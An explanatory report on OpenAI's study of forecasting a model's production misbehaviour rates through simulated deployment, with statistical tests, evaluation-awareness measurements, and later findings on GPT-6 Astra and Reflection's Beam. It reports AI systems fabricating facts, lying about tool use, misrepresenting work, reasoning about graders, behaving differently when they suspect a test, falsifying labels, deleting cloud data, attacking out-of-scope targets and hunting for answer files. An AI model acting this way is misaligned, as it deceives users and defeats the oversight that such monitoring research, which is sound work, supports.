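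The study analyses about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, some 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and the rest with three earlier models. They come only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample excludes traffic from enterprise customers, the API and the coding agent Codex, as well as conversations with attached files.

Eleven of the 20 categories concern harmful content, such as hate, sexual content or encouraging emotional dependence. Most of the other nine concern dishonesty, such as "fabricated facts", where the model presents something as true although its own reasoning indicates that it isn't, and "calculator hacking", where it uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, was the judge. For those nine categories, it also read the chain of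 thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It later made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the production results. The main results use these later forecasts, which the team made before seeing the outcome but not entirely before deployment. After seeing the results, the team found two mistakes in the figures used for comparison, both of which favoured its method. One was a transcription error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 responses instead of 267.7.

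The team had predicted that its forecasts would beat two simpler ones. The first assumes that every rate stays the same as in the previous model's deployment. The second starts from "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, and uses past data to convert the results into production rates. It covers only nine categories. The score for each forecast was the negative log-likelihood, a penalty that grows the less probable the forecast made the observed count. The table gives the p-values for the two predictions:

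| Forecasts | Better than the old rates | Better than challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, before seeing the results | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After correcting the mistakes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The first prediction failed every time. In the corrected analysis, the forecasts had a lower penalty than the old rates in 11 of 20 categories but a slightly higher one on average. Compared with the old rates, the forecasts did worst on fabricated facts, where the forecast was 127 per 100,000, the old rate 268 and the real rate 322. They did best on lying about tools, where the forecast was 198, the old rate 65 and the real rate 207. These two results nearly cancel out, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining difference. The second prediction did better, but the researchers say its final p-value should not count as confirmation because they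 corrected the data after seeing the outcome.

### How close the forecasts came

The simulation was better at predicting whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. Among harmful-content categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for challenging prompts. Across all 20 categories, it was correct for 84% of changes at least that large.

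The 92% and 54% figures come from only 13 cases, of which the simulation predicted 12 correctly and the challenging prompts 7. Three of the five cases that make up the difference concern extremism. Every model's unsafe rate on the challenging prompts for that category was 0.0%, and the study counts a tie as a wrong prediction. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7.

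Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, over 60 forecasts for three models. The correlation is high mostly because the categories' rates differ so much. Fabricated facts are more than a hundred times as common as remarks about being in an evaluation, and any sensible forecast will get that right. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

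OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a behaviour with a real rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically have a forecast of about 15 or 6.7. The worst errors were roughly ten times as large. The worst for GPT-5.4 was calculator hacking, which was forecast at 1.7 per 100,000 and occurred at 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

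Williams and colleagues stress that the simulation was closer than the old rates in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison is a little unfair to the old rates, which are by definition wrong by at least that factor in all 11. The old rates were closer in six of the other nine categories. A developer choosing a reference before release doesn't know which categories will change.

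### The energy test on the published rates

The following calculation, which is not part of OpenAI's study, illustrates the energy test by applying it to the forecast and real behaviour rates for GPT-5.4. It treats the forecasts as an exact reference and the 20 categories as mutually exclusive, although one response can belong to several. All other responses go into a 21st category, "none", with a forecast share of 98.78% and a real share of 98.56%. The calculation assumes a sample of 700,000 responses, although the published rates come from a validation split that may be smaller.

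With the discrete distance, the energy statistic is 7.00. If the forecasts were right, it would average 0.024 and exceed 0.066 only 5% of the time. Pearson's statistic is 7,708, compared with an expected 20. Both tests reject the forecasts overwhelmingly, but for different reasons:

| Category | Forecast per 100,000 | Real rate per 100,000 | Share of energy statistic | Share of Pearson's statistic |
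|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98,778 | 98,556 | 49.6% | 0.05% |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 38.1% | 27.2% |
| Conceals uncertainty | 339.0 | 246.8 | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 1.1% | 60.0% |
| Emotional reliance | 10.6 | 32.1 | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| The other 16 | 743.1 | 807.9 | 2.3% | 6.6% |

The assumptions barely affect the overall result. With the same shares, the energy statistic would be above its alarm line in any sample of more than about 6,600 responses. The forecasts are themselves estimates, and allowing for their error raises the alarm line. But if they came from 200,000 simulated responses, about as many as the study's GPT-5.2 conversations, the line for 700,000 real responses would rise only to 0.30. Leaving out "none" would halve the statistic to 3.5.

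Comparing GPT-5.4's real rates with GPT-5.2's old rates gives an energy statistic of 5.8 and a Pearson's statistic of about 3,400. Both are lower than for the forecasts, so the old rates were a slightly better reference. This fits the failure of the team's first prediction.

The energy statistic of 7.00 is large, but it corresponds to a small distance, equivalent to moving 0.22 percentage points of responses from one category to another. A developer with a tolerance of half a percentage point would accept the forecast, including its 21-fold error for calculator hacking. For rare behaviours, it makes more sense to set the tolerance as a ratio for each category. Five real rates were more than twice the forecast (calculator hacking, extremism, emotional reliance, fabricated facts and claims of real-world experiences), and none was less than half.

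The energy test is also insensitive to a change in a single rare behaviour, such as calculator hacking. Suppose that 33.5 responses per 100,000 moved from "none" to calculator hacking and every other forecast was right. The energy test would need about 240,000 responses to have a 50% chance of raising an alarm. With 10,000 responses, the forecast number of calculator hacking cases is 0.17, and an exact binomial test on that category alone would raise an alarm at two. It would detect the change 87% of the time, or 68% with a Bonferroni correction for 20 categories, which raises the threshold to three cases.

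The exact test depends on a forecast that may be based on very few cases, since a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 is only three or four cases in 200,000 simulated responses. The upper end of a 95% confidence interval for three cases is 4.4 per 100,000. If that were the reference rate, the uncorrected test would also need three cases to raise an alarm, and would still have 68% power.

### The simulation or the prompts

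To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 through the simulation again, this time on prompts from its own traffic. This 5.4 → 5.4 rate divides the error of each forecast into two factors:

forecast / real rate = (5.4 → 5.2 rate / 5.4 → 5.4 rate) × (5.4 → 5.4 rate / real rate).

The first factor is the effect of using prompts from the older model's users, since the model and the simulation stay the same. The second is the effect of the simulation, since the model and the source of the prompts stay the same. If one factor is above 1 and the other is below 1, they partly cancel.

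The largest errors came mainly from the simulation. If it had matched the production environment perfectly, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated responses with different software from what ChatGPT runs on, a mismatch they have since fixed. The energy test would therefore have raised an alarm here largely because of how the developer ran the model before release.

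A developer can use the same procedure to investigate an alarm. If the deployed model's simulated responses to current prompts match production but not the forecast, the prompts have probably changed. If the simulated responses don't match production, either the simulation is unrealistic or the service is no longer running the model the developer thinks it is.

Realism is harder to achieve for agents, whose next step depends on files, websites and other things that may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the developer wants to forecast. OpenAI therefore uses a second language model to simulate the tools. This second model has access to the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only versions of online services.

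The researchers tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge had to pick the real continuation from a pair in which the other was simulated. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The simulated rates of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4 were also similar to the real ones. The team had improved both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, so the results may be worse on a new kind of task.

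### Ordinary variation from week to week

Misbehaviour rates also change while the same model is in use. The researchers compared weekly rates within each deployment and between successive deployments, leaving out GPT-5.4 because they had too little data. The median variation was larger within a deployment than between adjacent ones. Variation between deployments was larger only above the 75th percentile, so the largest changes tended to come with a new model.

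OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, and made other adjustments during these periods, so the variation doesn't show that an unchanged system behaved differently. A monitor should report some of this variation.

Some of it is also chance. The study has about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.1 over four weeks, or 50,000 a week if they were spread evenly. A misbehaviour with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would then occur about five times a week. Even if the true rate stayed constant, the counts in two such weeks would differ by a factor of 1.5 or more more than half the time.

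For more common behaviours, chance is a less likely explanation for a difference between forecast and production, and strict equality is a poor null hypothesis. Suppose the share of responses with fabricated facts rises from 0.30% to 0.36% for a week, and the share labelled "none" falls by the same amount. In a sample of 700,000 responses, this adds 0.5 to the energy statistic, more than seven times the alarm line in the calculation above. The alarm would be correct, but a developer who got one whenever a rate changed by a fifth would soon ignore them.

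If a category's true rate varies between weeks with a relative standard deviation v, the variance of its observed share in a week is approximately

p(1 − p)/n + v²p².

Only the first term shrinks as the developer samples more responses. With a share of 0.3% and v = 20%, the two terms are equal at about 8,300 responses. Beyond that, ordinary variation between weeks is larger than sampling error, so a larger sample adds little information about whether this week is unusual.

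In principle, a developer could estimate the covariance matrix from weekly shares, treating weeks as the earlier correction for clustering treats conversations. But the study's periods last only two to 14 weeks, far too few to estimate how 21 categories vary together. A simpler approach is to set each category's tolerance from how much its share varied in earlier weeks. Williams and colleagues also suggest taking prompts from the most recent traffic, because they suspect that drawing theirs from a longer period made the forecasts worse.

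### When a test looks like a test

A reference can also be wrong because the model recognises the evaluation. The study measured this evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2's responses in three ways. Separate copies of the model classified transcripts as evaluations or real conversations. One monitor checked the chain of thought for remarks about being in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether the model pursues unwanted goals or breaks rules), and another checked it for "metagaming", or reasoning about grading and oversight.

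| | Alignment evaluations | Production traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as an evaluation | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Model mentions being in an alignment evaluation | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 62–76% | 0.12% |

The 98.9–100% range also covers the study's tests of coding, mathematics and other abilities. Simulated deployment was much closer to production, with all three rates within a factor of 2.6. OpenAI reports that 5.1% of simulated traffic was classified as evaluations.

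These figures don't show that GPT-5.2 behaved differently in 99% of evaluations. The classifier was given a finished transcript and a direct question about it, and it relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". It misclassified real traffic mostly when users were testing the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

The effect on the reference depends on how often awareness changes the model's behaviour. Let a be the share of evaluation responses in which it does and b the share in deployment. If the model's category shares are w when awareness affects it and u when it doesn't, the deployed shares differ from the reference by

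(a − b)(u − w),

and the energy distance is (a − b)² Σ(uᵢ − wᵢ)². Suppose that a model misbehaves in 2% of responses normally and 0.5% when it is on its best behaviour. If awareness affects three quarters of evaluation responses and almost no deployed ones, the reference is 0.875% and the real rate is 2%. With enough data, the test will raise an alarm for a model that hasn't changed at all.

Nobody knows the value of *a* for most evaluations, and the evidence on whether evaluation awareness affects behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises several experiments. Abdelnabi and Salem found that raising or lowering a model's awareness changed its safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied by model. Schoen and colleagues found that adding or removing reasoning about being evaluated changed how often a model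 took covert actions. Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

A model may recognise an evaluation without mentioning it in its chain of thought. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of six models, and for all six the classifiers distinguished evaluation prompts from deployment prompts better than chance. The models therefore represent some difference between the two kinds of prompt, though it could be one of format and need not affect their behaviour.

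The error can go in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it concludes that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. A developer therefore can't correct the reference by assuming that real behaviour is always worse.

A more basic problem with using many traditional evaluations as a reference is that their prompts are deliberately difficult. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe responses to 6.7% of the challenging prompts about sexual content, but the rate of such responses in production was 0.11%. The two rates differ by a factor of about 60, before accounting for any effect of evaluation awareness.

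### Newer models and other developers

OpenAI also estimated rates of disallowed content on production-like traffic before releasing GPT-5.5. For GPT-6 Astra, it simulated 54,218 coding tasks from its employees. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same tasks. A serious flag means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking.

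The simulation was less convincing than in the earlier experiment. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. A judge asked to pick the real continuation chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, down from 49.5%. However, the original traffic came from several models, so Astra might show more awareness in real use too. Rates of metagaming were almost identical in simulated and real traffic.

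Test awareness would have little effect on a reference if the chain of thought reveals all of Astra's awareness. Even if Astra never misbehaved when it was aware of a test, and was aware in only 0.76% of real tasks, the simulation would understate its real misbehaviour by about 9%, much less than the typical forecast error of 50%. The comparison with Sol also held when OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed awareness.

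But the judge relied on the model's chain of thought, and Astra's reveals less about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models. If a judge caught half as many of a new model's violations as a result, the number of flags would halve without any change in behaviour. OpenAI finds that highly destructive actions are usually visible without the reasoning, so this matters more for subtle deception than for deleted files.

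Apollo Research, an outside tester of Astra, found that the model falsified data labels in only 17 of 10,000 runs of one task. But across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at one reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Because of this awareness and the short time it had for testing, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

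The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises. Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 exercises when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks such targets only when it correctly believes it is in a simulation, the first figure overstates how often it would attack them in the real world.

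Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a simpler check of "evaluability", the extent to which behaviour in tests matches behaviour after release. A judge looked for remarks about being tested in Beam's responses to the company's safety evaluations and to ordinary user prompts. The rates were similar except in evaluations designed to trick the model into breaking its rules, where Beam's responses sometimes pointed out the attempt. Reflection notes that a lack of such remarks doesn't prove that the model is unaware of being tested. In separate biology tasks, Beam was among the models that most actively searched their test environment for files that looked like grading instructions or expected answers.

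Reflection's ordinary prompts came from WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, rather than from Beam's users. OpenAI has tested how well WildChat can replace private traffic. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models write new responses in about 100,000 WildChat conversations. The resulting misbehaviour rates had a correlation of 0.65 with production rates, and 95% were within a factor of about 11 of them. In the main study, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data.

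An outside auditor could use such a reference to rank models or to notice a very large increase. It is too inaccurate for an energy test of equality, because the test would reject equality with any sizeable sample. It is also least reliable for the behaviours that matter most in agents. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors for six categories related to tools and multi-step tasks, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting completed work, were about 37 times as large as for the other categories. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations they used contain at most two user messages, so failures that develop over a long task have few opportunities to appear.
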